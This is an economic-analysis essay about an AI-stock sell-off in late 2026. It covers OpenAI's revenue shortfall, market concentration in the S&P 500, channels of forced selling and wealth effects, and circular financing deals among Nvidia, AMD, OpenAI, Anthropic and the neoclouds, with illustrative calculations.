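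Growth of 77% in one quarter disappointed investors because they had already heard a higher figure. It would have delighted investors in almost any other company. OpenAI still expected rapid growth. Dina cites a Bloomberg report from the following day that the company expected annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year.

### From the midterm elections to Anthropic's listing

Worries about borrowing followed in mid-October, and CoreWeave's bonds fell. On 3 November, American voters gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. The party had promised to regulate AI more strictly and slow the construction of data centres, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Democrats also won the governorship of Texas, an important state for the buildout, and voters backed moratoriums on data centres.

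The Dow Jones index rose 3% on 4 November, its best day after a midterm election since 1982 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). But the next day the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315, 11.9% below its October record, and the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025.

Shares in suppliers to the buildout fell the most. Nvidia fell 9.3%, its competitor AMD 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8%, and the turbine maker GE Vernova 7.5%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell between 2% and 4%. This is roughly what one would expect if investors feared limits on new data centres, because suppliers would sell less, while hyperscalers would keep their existing data centres and might save some cash. Still, most of the election results had been public for a day, so it is hard to be sure that they caused the fall.

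Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November amid a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese agent. The company's shares fell even though it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, more than double that of a year earlier, and raised its forecast for 2027.

Many investors hoped that Anthropic's listing would improve the mood. The company raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest share offering ever. It sold the shares at $83, and they rose as high as $115.10 that day before falling back. On 20 November they fell 8.5% to close at $88.91, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*.

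Nvidia fell 14% on the same day, and the Nasdaq fell 5.3%. Reuters had also reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, was examining possible accounting problems at Nvidia. The Nasdaq lost 10% over the week, its largest weekly loss since March 2020. Since 6 October, it had fallen 17.9%, the S&P 500 11.6% and Nvidia 47.5%.

### The rally and the fall of 4 December

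Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the company's shares rose sharply. Anthropic's shares fell for another day, to about $76, and then recovered. By 4 December they were at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

More bad news came late on Thursday 3 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the Journal partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. One early tester praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer, but "genuinely hated" parts of the model and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming.

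Unlike GPT-5, GPT-6.2 seems to have been both a technical and a commercial disappointment. Customers had more alternatives in 2026, including a new Google model, Neon, that was winning users on OpenRouter. OpenAI had also paused its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, when the growth stopped. None of the reports attributes the stalled growth to that decision, but having less to sell probably reduced OpenAI's sales.

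The size of the shortfall is consistent with what OpenAI had told investors in October. OpenAI would have had to reach about $63 billion by the end of November to grow steadily from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months. The actual $50 billion was 20% less than that.

The shortfall was still tiny compared with OpenAI's cash, which exceeded $130 billion at the end of September. If the target rose from $50 billion to $63 billion over two months, OpenAI earned about $1 billion less than planned. The danger is in the following years, because OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). OpenAI also expected to spend $45 billion more than it earned in 2026 and was struggling to complete a smaller funding round than it had planned.

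Two months is a short period, and annualised revenue is an erratic measure. OpenAI calculates it partly by projecting recent use of its products over a year, so an unusually busy September would have exaggerated both the growth up to that month and the stagnation afterwards. A source close to the company told CNBC that OpenAI believed its broader trends remained strong. OpenAI itself pointed to growing income from advertising and cybersecurity.

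Nvidia also had problems that week. Huang appeared before a Senate committee on Thursday. On Friday the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly accounts with the SEC. Nvidia had presented its results more than two weeks earlier, and companies usually file soon after doing so. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, had said on Tuesday that the company needed more time to work through its risks (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). A late filing and an inquiry give investors less reason to trust the accounts, even though neither shows that anything in them is wrong.

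Shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, fell sharply in Tokyo, and South Korean shares fell too, according to trend.at's *OpenAI verfehlt interne Umsatzziele deutlich* (2026). In New York, Nvidia lost almost 8% and CoreWeave 12%. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That was about 7% above its level on 20 November and almost the same as on 5 November.

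### How much of the fall was progress news

Three episodes account for most of the Nasdaq's 17.9% fall between 6 October and 20 November. The index lost 1.25% on 8 October, 5.5% on 5 November and 10% in the week to 20 November, or 16% compounded. Only the loss on 8 October clearly followed news about AI revenue, and it makes up about 7% of the total decline.

This test is crude because investors may take weeks to act on news. It also leaves out 4 December, when OpenAI's revenue was again one of the main stories. The table compares that day with the earlier falls.

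| Date | Main news | Nvidia | AMD | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | OpenAI's revenue lower than reported | −2.9% | −4% | −8% |
| 5 November | Aftermath of the midterm elections | −9.3% | −17.3% | −9.8% |
| 4 December | OpenAI misses its target; Nvidia's filing is late | −8% | −8% | −12% |

CoreWeave fell far more than the two chipmakers on 8 October and 50% more on 4 December, but it did not fall more than they did on 5 November. Since CoreWeave depends on OpenAI as a customer, this suggests that investors did respond to OpenAI's revenue on 8 October and 4 December. The late filing can explain Nvidia's loss on 4 December, but not why AMD fell as much, because trouble at Nvidia might even bring AMD customers.

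Anthropic's shares gained 4% that day, so investors probably thought that OpenAI was losing customers to its rivals. If they had concluded that nobody wanted to pay for AI, they would have sold Anthropic as well. A shift of customers to rivals would be bad for lenders who rely on rent from OpenAI, but not disastrous for chip demand.

Higher interest rates explain little of the sudden falls. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September for the first time in more than three years, and the yield on 10-year government debt was near 5% by 23 November. But on 5 November that yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, which should have helped share prices. The rise from 4.84% to 5% would reduce the value of Far, the imaginary company with a single profit ten years away, by less than 2%. For Far's value to fall as much as the Nasdaq did, its discount rate would have to rise from 10% to more than 12%.

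Higher interest rates also affect companies that borrow, but seldom enough to make them abandon a project. An extra quarter of a percentage point would add about $100 million a year to the interest on a $41 billion data-centre campus. Lenders can do more harm by demanding a much higher credit spread or refusing to lend.

The scandal at Nvidia affected Nvidia much more than the market. Its shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November, cutting its value by roughly $0.9 trillion. Croucher puts the total loss for Nasdaq companies that week at more than $4 trillion. Other companies therefore accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss, although some investors may have sold shares in them because of what was happening at Nvidia.

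The role of politics is harder to judge. A moratorium on data centres would slow the growth of compute no matter how good AI became, so investors were right to take it seriously. But the fall came a day later, which suggests that something else contributed.

News about AI revenue may have mattered more than the day-by-day count suggests. NPR reported that the November falls followed weeks of doubt about whether spending on AI could continue, which depends on how much customers will eventually pay. A company that clearly earned enough to pay for its data centres would have had less to fear from higher interest rates or a sceptical Congress. Disappointing revenue therefore probably made investors more sensitive to the other bad news, but nobody has measured by how much.

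Good technical news did not prevent the fall. On 6 October, the day of Nvidia's record, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was produced with AI. These results are remarkable, but they bring in almost no revenue by themselves, and investors had no obvious way to forecast profits from them.

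During a takeoff, a lab cannot rely on scientific success to keep its funding. AI that can do original mathematics may soon speed up AI research too, but the companies building it could look worse to investors for months because they must pay for compute long before the discoveries become products.

### The case for sentiment

Some analysts thought investors had simply lost their nerve. Dan Ives described the November falls as a "perfect storm" of unrelated worries and thought selling was a mistake. Michael Monaghan of Founder ETFs, quoted by Bomey, said the market was "selling first and asking questions later". They could point to Nvidia's doubled revenue and the ECB's finding that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations.

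Anthropic's share price gives this view some support. It fell from $115 to $76 in three trading days, then rose to $120 by 4 December. A sober estimate of the company's profits over the coming decades is unlikely to have fallen by a third and then risen by more than half in about two weeks. But newly listed shares often swing wildly because investors have not yet agreed on a price.

Nvidia's results are weaker evidence than they seem, because its revenue reflects the same chip spending by hyperscalers, neoclouds and labs that investors worried was too high. Telecom suppliers also had excellent sales in the late 1990s, until their customers ran out of money. The hyperscalers' earnings are more reassuring, but much of that income still comes from their older businesses.

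Revenue from the users of AI would be better evidence of demand. Before the sell-off, sources told Reuters that Anthropic was on course for annualised revenue of $100 billion by the end of 2026, compared with $65 billion in July. If it reaches that figure, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI will have grown quickly even with no growth at OpenAI, and the optimists will have been largely right about demand. They could still be wrong about OpenAI, which made its commitments on the assumption that it would keep growing too.

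Investors might also stay pessimistic for a long time. Hank Smith, head of investment strategy at Haverford Trust, told NPR that this sell-off would last longer than earlier ones and that AI could stay out of favour through 2027. Most hyperscalers would then have to raise money several times before the mood improved, even if the pessimists were wrong about AI.

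## Why a fall in a few AI stocks moves the whole market

Between 6 October and 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, although most of its 500 companies neither build data centres nor sell anything to them. A few AI companies make up a large part of the index, which explains some of the fall. The rest depends on whether investors who lose money on AI shares sell other assets too. Lenders to the AI buildout, such as insurers and investment funds, also own shares, so a fall across the whole market could leave them with less to lend.

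### How much of the index depends on AI

The S&P 500 weights companies by market value, so a company that makes up 7% of the total value has a weight of 7%. According to the American bank Chase, the ten largest companies had a combined weight of about 38% in mid-2026. That is about ten percentage points more than in the dot-com era. *In the Shadows of Giants* (Edwards and Didio), a study by the company that runs the index, found a similar level in mid-2025, the highest since the mid-1960s.

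| Part of the S&P 500 | Share of total value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 7% | 2026 |
| Five largest companies | about 30% | November 2025 |
| Ten largest companies | about 38% | mid-2026 |
| Twenty largest companies | 50.8% | October 2025 |
| Information technology sector | nearly 40% | 2026 |

Value The Markets' *The Impact of Ten Companies on S&P 500 Market Concentration* gives Nvidia's weight, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* gives the figure for the five largest companies. Benzinga's *These 20 Stocks Now Make Up Half Of The S&P 500* (2025) took the figure for twenty companies from a trade association of securities firms. The exchange operator CME Group gives the technology sector's share, which was just under 7% in 1990.

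These figures measure the weight of AI only roughly. Interactive Brokers notes that the largest companies include the drugmaker Eli Lilly and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. The technology sector leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the index classifies under other industries, but includes software firms that AI may harm. A reasonable guess is that companies whose value depends heavily on AI make up about 40% of the index.

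A company can have a large weight in the index because it earns a large share of the index's total profits, or because investors pay more for each dollar it earns. In its 2025 review, the ECB therefore compared the ten largest companies' share of the index's value with their share of its net income. Benzinga reports that fast-growing technology companies had a much smaller share of earnings than of value.

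Suppose the ten largest companies make up 38% of the index's value and earn 30% of its profits. The price of a dollar of their profit, relative to a dollar earned by the other companies, is

(38 ÷ 30) ÷ (62 ÷ 70) = 1.43

so investors pay 43% more for it. If they stopped paying this premium, the ten companies would lose 30% of their value and the index would fall by about 11%, even if nobody's profits changed. If the ten companies earned 38% of the profits, there would be no premium to lose. Their shares could then still fall if their profits did.

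### Weight times return

How much one company moves the index depends on its weight and its return:

Contribution to the index = weight at the start × return

On 27 January 2025, when investors reacted to DeepSeek R1, Nvidia lost $589 billion, or 17% of its value, which implies it had been worth about $3.5 trillion. The whole index was worth roughly $53 trillion, so Nvidia made up about 6.5% of it. Nvidia's fall therefore lowered the index by 1.1 percentage points (6.5% × 17%), about three-quarters of the index's 1.5% fall. If every company had the same weight of 0.2%, Nvidia's fall would have lowered the index by only 0.03 points.

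Broadcom, which made up about 2% of the index, fell more than 16% that day and took off another third of a percentage point. Together, Nvidia and Broadcom accounted for nearly all of the index's fall. The other stocks hardly moved on average, because gains at companies such as Apple roughly offset losses at power producers. Someone who saw only the index might have thought the whole market was in trouble.

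The autumn of 2026 was different. Nvidia's weight was probably between 7% and 8% at its October peak, and the table uses 7.5%.

| | 27 January 2025 | 6 October to 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's weight at the start | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Nvidia's return | −17% | −47.5% |
| Nvidia's contribution | −1.1 points | −3.6 points |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −11.6% |
| Nvidia's part of the fall | about 74% | about 31% |
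| Average return of the other companies | −0.4% | −8.7% |

Nvidia lost nearly half its value in the autumn but caused less than a third of the S&P 500's 11.6% fall. If the index's technology companies, which had a weight of 40%, fell by 17.9% like the Nasdaq, they would account for about 7 percentage points of the fall. The remaining companies would have fallen by about 7% on average, a substantial loss for businesses such as banks, retailers and drugmakers.

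The worst single day, 5 November, looks similar. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, and Nvidia's 9.3% loss contributed about 0.7 percentage points of that. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell by no more than 4% and together made up at most a quarter of the index, so they contributed no more than one percentage point. More than half of the fall must have come from other companies. Some of these were smaller AI suppliers such as AMD, but they can hardly explain all of it.

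This doesn't prove that losses spread from AI shares to the others. The midterm elections, the war and rising interest rates could have hurt many companies directly. But there are several ways in which a loss on AI shares can lead investors to sell other shares.

### Index funds and pension savers

An *index fund* holds every company in an index in proportion to its weight. If a saver takes $1,000 out of an S&P 500 fund because of bad news about AI, the fund sells about $75 of Nvidia and $925 of everything else. Shares in a supermarket chain may therefore fall a little because investors are worried about AI.

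Interactive Brokers also blames index funds for making the market more concentrated, because they buy the largest companies simply for being large, but this is only partly convincing. A fund that receives new money buys each company in proportion to its existing weight, which doesn't favour the largest unless this proportional buying raises their prices by a larger percentage. When Nvidia's price falls, its weight in the fund falls automatically, so the fund doesn't have to trade.

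Index funds therefore spread a fall only if savers withdraw their money, and so far many have put more in. The ECB found that small investors' share of US stock trading rose from an average of 14% in the 2010s to 19% since 2020, and that it held steady or rose when prices fell. Many of them seem to buy after a fall because earlier falls ended quickly, so they might stop if a slump lasted a year.

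Pension funds can steady the market as well. Suppose a fund wants to keep 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds, and its shares fall by a fifth. Shares now make up only about 55% of the total, so the fund sells bonds and buys shares to get back to 60%. It can do this because its members usually can't withdraw their savings until they retire.

### Investors who have to sell

Investors who have borrowed have much less choice about whether to sell. In *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system, warns about forced selling by hedge funds, option sellers and leveraged funds.

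Leveraged exchange-traded funds are the easiest case to calculate. They promise a multiple of a share's or an index's return each day. A fund with $1 billion of its investors' money that promises twice Nvidia's return needs $2 billion of exposure to Nvidia. If Nvidia falls 17%, the exposure shrinks to $1.66 billion and the investors' money to $0.66 billion. The fund now needs only $1.32 billion of exposure, so it has to sell $340 million before the day ends. In general, a fund that promises L times the daily return and starts the day with assets A has to sell

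L × (L − 1) × A × the percentage fall

A fund that promises three times the return would have to sell three times as much, about $1 billion. Funds that bet against a share (L = −1) also have to sell after a fall, because their bet has to grow along with their profits. All these sales follow a fixed rule, so other traders who know it can sell first.

Losses can also spread to companies that have nothing to do with AI through *margin calls*, when a lender demands cash or more collateral after the collateral has lost value. The imaginary fund that had borrowed against its shares in Far had to sell $2 million of them to get back within its loan limit, because each sale also reduced the collateral. If it had also owned unpledged shares or bonds, it could have sold $0.8 million of those and kept all its shares in Far. A fund that still believes in AI therefore has a good reason to sell its other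 investments instead.

Hedge funds can make this worse because many hold the same popular shares, so one fund's sales can force others to sell. They may also sell in other markets. According to the Bank of England, as reported by Morningstar, losses on shares in a more severe shock could lead global investors to cut their positions in government bonds. The Bank also heard from market participants that hedge funds had helped push up French government bond yields in 2026 by reducing their borrowing. That had more to do with French politics than with AI, but it shows that such sales can move even a very large market.

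The Bank of England found that hedge funds' selling in November 2026 had little effect on other markets. This is reassuring, but a 10% fall in the Nasdaq in one week is mild compared with the dot-com crash, when the index lost more than three-quarters of its value. Hedge funds' borrowing is also still high by historical standards.

### Holders outside the United States

Foreigners own a large part of the American stock market. The IMF calculated in April 2026 that net gains on shares had added nearly $6 trillion to the rest of the world's international wealth, mostly at the expense of the United States, whose liabilities to foreigners rose with the value of the shares they held. A crash would reverse part of these gains. ECB vice-president Vujčić warned in November that euro-area investment funds had greatly increased their holdings of AI shares and debt, and that households keep a growing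 part of their savings in these funds (The Brussels Times' *The rush towards AI could prove costly for investors, ECB warns* (2026)).

Euro-area banks have little direct exposure to AI, according to the ECB, but could lose money through their links with funds. European companies might even gain. The ECB said in 2025 that investors leaving American technology could move their money into European shares, which depend less on it. The three largest companies make up only about 10% of the EURO STOXX index's value.

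### Households that spend less

Even if nobody has to sell, people who feel poorer may spend less, which economists call the *wealth effect*. Shares make up about 30% of American households' assets, according to the IMF, and the proportion has been rising since the 2008 financial crisis. Much of the increase is in funds that track the S&P 500, largely in retirement accounts.

*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates how much share wealth affects spending by comparing parts of the United States where people own many shares with parts where they own few. When share prices rose, employment and pay in local businesses such as shops and restaurants grew faster in places with more share wealth. The results imply that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth.

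The index was worth roughly $75 trillion at its October 2026 peak, so a fall of 11.6% erased about $8.7 trillion of its value. If American households had owned all the shares, they would have cut their spending by about $280 billion a year, or less than 1% of the country's output. The true effect is smaller, because foreigners and institutions own many of the shares and prices partly recovered in the following weeks.

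A crash like the one that began in 2000 would be far worse. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Gita Gopinath, the IMF's former second-in-command, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a fall of the same size would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of a year's US output, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She expected it to reduce consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and economic growth by about two.

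Her figures fit the research on the wealth effect. If people cut their annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a loss of $20 trillion would reduce spending by $640 billion a year, or about 2% of output. Her figures leave out any fall in investment, so the recession would be deeper if companies stopped building data centres at the same time. In January 2026, the IMF considered a milder case, in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter lending would lower world growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

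Central banks could limit the damage by cutting interest rates, as the Federal Reserve did eleven times in 2001. They were less able to do this in late 2026, when inflation was high and the Federal Reserve had just started raising rates. The Bank of England also says that rising public debt has made it harder for governments to respond to a shock.

*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes an IMF official who listed rising bond yields and cyberattacks as dangers alongside AI shares. These dangers could arrive together, since higher yields also lower the present value of AI profits expected far in the future.

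### Real profits and little debt

Many investors think these warnings rely too much on the comparison with 2000, when many of the companies that crashed had never made a profit. In November 2025 the ECB itself stressed that the giant cloud companies had high profit margins, fast-growing earnings, little debt and businesses besides AI. If a few companies earn much of the profit, they should also make up much of the index. Edwards and Didio find no simple link between a concentrated market and poor returns afterwards.

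Shares were still expensive relative to earnings. The IMF calculated that, before the war in the Middle East began in early 2026, S&P 500 earnings per share would have had to grow by nearly 30% a year for the price-to-earnings ratio to return to its ten-year median by 2027. Analysts expected much slower growth. However, the IMF also found that the gap between share prices and its estimates of fair value was well below past peaks.

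A fall in share prices also rarely causes a financial crisis by itself. In October 1987 the S&P 500 lost a fifth of its value in one day, and no recession followed. *Leveraged Bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) studied share and housing booms in 17 countries over about 140 years and found that the damage depended mainly on credit. When borrowing had grown quickly during the boom, a crisis was more likely and the recession afterwards was deeper. Losses on loans can spread further than losses on shares, because a bank or fund that loses half of its loans may be unable to pay others.

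The hyperscalers' low debt was a strong argument for calm in 2025, but the argument weakened in 2026 as they spent more than they earned and borrowed the difference. A year after praising their low debt, the ECB warned that borrowing for AI could spread losses beyond the stock market (The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026)).

The profits may also be less secure than they look. The ECB suspected that some of the largest companies' earnings growth came from doing business with one another. If so, owning ten of them protects an investor less than owning ten unrelated companies would, because a cut in one company's spending would lower the others' profits.

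## Circular financing between chipmakers, cloud firms and AI labs

Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and several neoclouds, which all buy or rent its chips. It has also promised to pay some of its customers' rent if they cannot. This circular financing lets young companies build sooner than their own income would allow. But it also means bad news about one AI lab can reduce a chipmaker's sales and the value of its investments at the same time.

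### One dollar around the loop

Suppose a chipmaker buys $1 of new shares in an AI lab. The lab uses the dollar to rent compute from a cloud company, which uses it to buy chips from the chipmaker.

| Step | The payer records | The receiver records |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker buys shares in the lab | An asset worth $1 | $1 of new capital, which is not revenue |
| The lab rents compute from the cloud company | An expense of $1 | $1 of revenue |
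| The cloud company buys chips from the chipmaker | An asset worth $1, whose cost it spreads over several years | $1 of revenue, and the cost of making the chips |

The chipmaker now has its dollar back and also owns the shares. The cloud company and the chipmaker have together reported $2 of revenue, although nobody outside the loop has bought anything.

Nvidia's products cost it about 25 cents per dollar of sales. If a chipmaker with similar costs buys $1 of shares in a customer, and the customer spends that dollar on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker would report 75 cents of gross profit and would in effect have paid 25 cents for the shares. This is a bargain only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When chips are scarce, the chipmaker could have sold them to another customer for a dollar in cash, so the shares cost it the full dollar.

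In real deals, some of the dollar goes to electricity, buildings and staff and never returns to the chipmaker. The cloud company also has to buy the chips before it can rent them out, so it usually borrows. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Nvidia's investments help neoclouds cover the part of a purchase that lenders won't finance. If lenders will pay for three-quarters of the chips, $1 from the chipmaker lets a neocloud buy $4 worth. The chipmaker's sales can then exceed its investment, with lenders supplying the difference.

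If the lab's shares rise in value, the chipmaker adds the increase to its profit too. Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of gains on shares in the six months to July 2026, about a sixth of its profit before tax. Most of these were paper gains on shares it still held. In the next quarter the gains were only $1.8 billion, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

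### The main deals

Headline amounts combine money a company has paid, money it has promised, and money it may never owe.

| Deal | What the companies announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia and OpenAI: shares** | Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of its systems (September 2025) | Nvidia instead agreed to a $30 billion investment in early 2026 |
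| **Nvidia and OpenAI: Ohio campus** | Nvidia would guarantee up to $105 billion of rent and power payments (August 2026) | The first guarantee should take effect in 2028 |
| **AMD and OpenAI** | OpenAI would install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and could receive up to 160 million AMD shares (October 2025) | OpenAI earns the shares in stages |
| **Oracle and OpenAI** | OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of compute over roughly five years (September 2025) | Payments should start in 2027 |
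| **Microsoft and Nvidia with Anthropic** | Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic would buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft (November 2025) | Anthropic received part of the investment in February 2026 |
| **Nvidia and CoreWeave** | Nvidia would buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, until April 2032 (September 2025) | Nvidia owes money only for unsold capacity |

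Nvidia never firmly committed to investing the $100 billion in OpenAI. The two companies had signed only a letter of intent, and Nvidia later invested less than a third of that amount. In July 2026, Nvidia also had yet to make $25 billion of the investments it had firmly agreed to make in AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

The Ohio guarantee is much larger, but Nvidia may never have to pay any of it. The developer SB Energy is to build the campus in nine phases and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Each phase has its own guarantee, which generally starts with the lease and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia must cover certain parts of the rent and power bills. Nvidia's obligation also ends if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing,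 land, power and chip purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

In return, the campus will use almost only Nvidia's equipment. Peddie reports in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* that Kress estimated each generation of chips there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At Nvidia's usual margin, the gross profit from one generation would exceed the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore an attractive bet for Nvidia, provided that somebody can pay for the chips. Besides guaranteeing the rent and supplying the equipment, Nvidia owns shares in both the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI.

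AMD has granted its customer OpenAI *warrants*, which are rights to buy 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the highest of which is $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion. The warrants are in effect a discount on the chips, and AMD deducts their cost from its revenue. But the discount shrinks when AMD's share price falls, which may be just when OpenAI finds it hardest to raise money elsewhere.

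Oracle does not finance OpenAI in this way, but it has to pay for data centres and chips before OpenAI pays it rent. Spread evenly over five years, the contract would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026, so OpenAI's ability to pay much of the rent depends on future growth or investment.

Anthropic's deal is less circular. Anthropic promised to pay Microsoft twice as much as it could receive from Microsoft and Nvidia together, so at least half of the money has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in July 2026, so it could plausibly pay the full amount from revenue.

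### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave works like insurance against unsold capacity. If CoreWeave had capacity that should rent for $1 billion a year but found customers for only $700 million of it, Nvidia would have to rent the remaining $300 million. CoreWeave put the initial value of the agreement at $6.3 billion. Nvidia also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026 and has built up a stake of about 10%, according to *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026).

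Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, counts the promise as a safeguard for CoreWeave's lenders. The safeguard is limited because Nvidia has not promised to repay CoreWeave's debts. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, notes that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded more than 16% in October despite the agreement.

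In mid-2026 Nvidia began offering other neoclouds similar terms. A neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agrees to rent the capacity, typically for six years. The neocloud can take the capacity back whenever an outside customer offers more, and Nvidia may receive part of the income. The neocloud therefore keeps most of the benefit of high rental prices, while Nvidia protects it from low ones. Nvidia will have to rent the most capacity when demand from other customers is weakest, which is also when new chips will be hardest to sell.

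Companies record support from Nvidia in different ways. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In*, found that CoreWeave and Nebius received cash from Nvidia, while another neocloud, IREN, counted the shares in its deal as part of the cost of its machines. An investor who looked only for cash payments would miss IREN's link to Nvidia.

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counts $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments by Nvidia and more than $7 billion of investments as of the July quarter. But almost two-thirds of the total is the guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus, so Nvidia's support for neoclouds themselves is much smaller than the title suggests.

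### A small model of the loop

Let X be a chipmaker's yearly sales to customers it does not fund, and S its sales to companies it does fund. If investors pay m dollars for each dollar of yearly sales, the chipmaker's value is

V = m(X + S)

Suppose the chipmaker invests a fraction a of its value in its customers each year, so that its investment is I = aV. For each dollar it invests, b dollars come back as chip sales, so S = bI. Substituting both into the first equation gives

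V = mX ÷ (1 − abm)

If m is 20, a is 2% and b is 0.9, then abm is 0.36, and the chipmaker is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 1.56 times as much as it would be without the loop.

Now suppose that outside sales fall by 10% and the chipmaker, which has become more cautious, halves the fraction that it invests.

| | Outside sales | Sales to funded companies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 billion | $56 billion | $3,125 billion |
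| After | $90 billion | $20 billion | $2,195 billion |

The chipmaker loses 30% of its value if it stops investing, but only 10% if it keeps investing 2% of its value each year. A chipmaker with no circular financing also loses 10%.

These numbers are illustrative, and investors may be less naive than in the model. If they paid only $5 for a dollar of sales to funded companies, the loop would add about 10% to the chipmaker's value, and the same bad news would cut it by 14%.

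The model also assumes that investment rises and falls with the share price. But Nvidia invests cash from its business, so a lower share price doesn't directly reduce what it can spend. By 18 November 2026 its shares had fallen by about a third from their October record while its sales kept growing, so investors were paying less for each dollar of sales. AMD fits the assumption better because it supports OpenAI with its own shares.

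### How much of Nvidia's revenue is in the loop

In the model, abm equals the share of the chipmaker's sales that comes from companies it funds, S ÷ (X + S). This share also equals b times the chipmaker's investment divided by its total sales, so one can estimate the size of the loop without knowing how investors value the company.

Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026. That was equal to 20% of its revenue over the same period, which was about $294 billion. If 90 cents of each dollar invested returned to Nvidia as sales, this money would make up 18% of its sales and add about 22% to its value. If sales not funded by its investments then fell by 10% and Nvidia halved its rate of investment, its value would fall by about 19%.

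But nobody outside Nvidia knows b. It could be well below 0.9, because Nvidia also invests in power producers and other companies that buy few chips, and because some customers would have bought chips without its help. It could also be above 1, because Nvidia's money helps neoclouds borrow more. If b were 0.5, the loop would make up 10% of sales, and if b were 2, it would make up 40%. Guarantees could also add sales without Nvidia buying any shares.

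Nvidia's published sales figures give only a loose upper limit on its direct sales to the neoclouds it funds. In the quarter to July 2026, hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion of its data-centre products. A second group, which includes neoclouds, industrial companies and governments, bought $40.3 billion, or 42% of total revenue. The neoclouds that Nvidia funds are only part of this second group, so direct sales to them must be below 42% of total revenue, and probably far below.

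The labs' share of Nvidia's revenue is harder to measure because they mostly rent chips through cloud companies. Nvidia estimates that one unnamed AI research company contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue through cloud companies, but it gives no percentage. OpenAI fits the description. If it is the company, some of the demand that appears to come from independent hyperscalers comes from a company that Nvidia funds.

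### Ordinary supplier finance or inflated demand

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has rejected the criticism several times. In August 2026 he said the investments would earn excellent returns and the risk was low (Mills, *Nvidia almighty*, 2026). In October he told a German newspaper that it was wrong to accuse Nvidia of inflating an AI bubble by investing in its customers (*Nvidia-Chef weist Kritik an Investitionen in Kunden zurück*, 2026).

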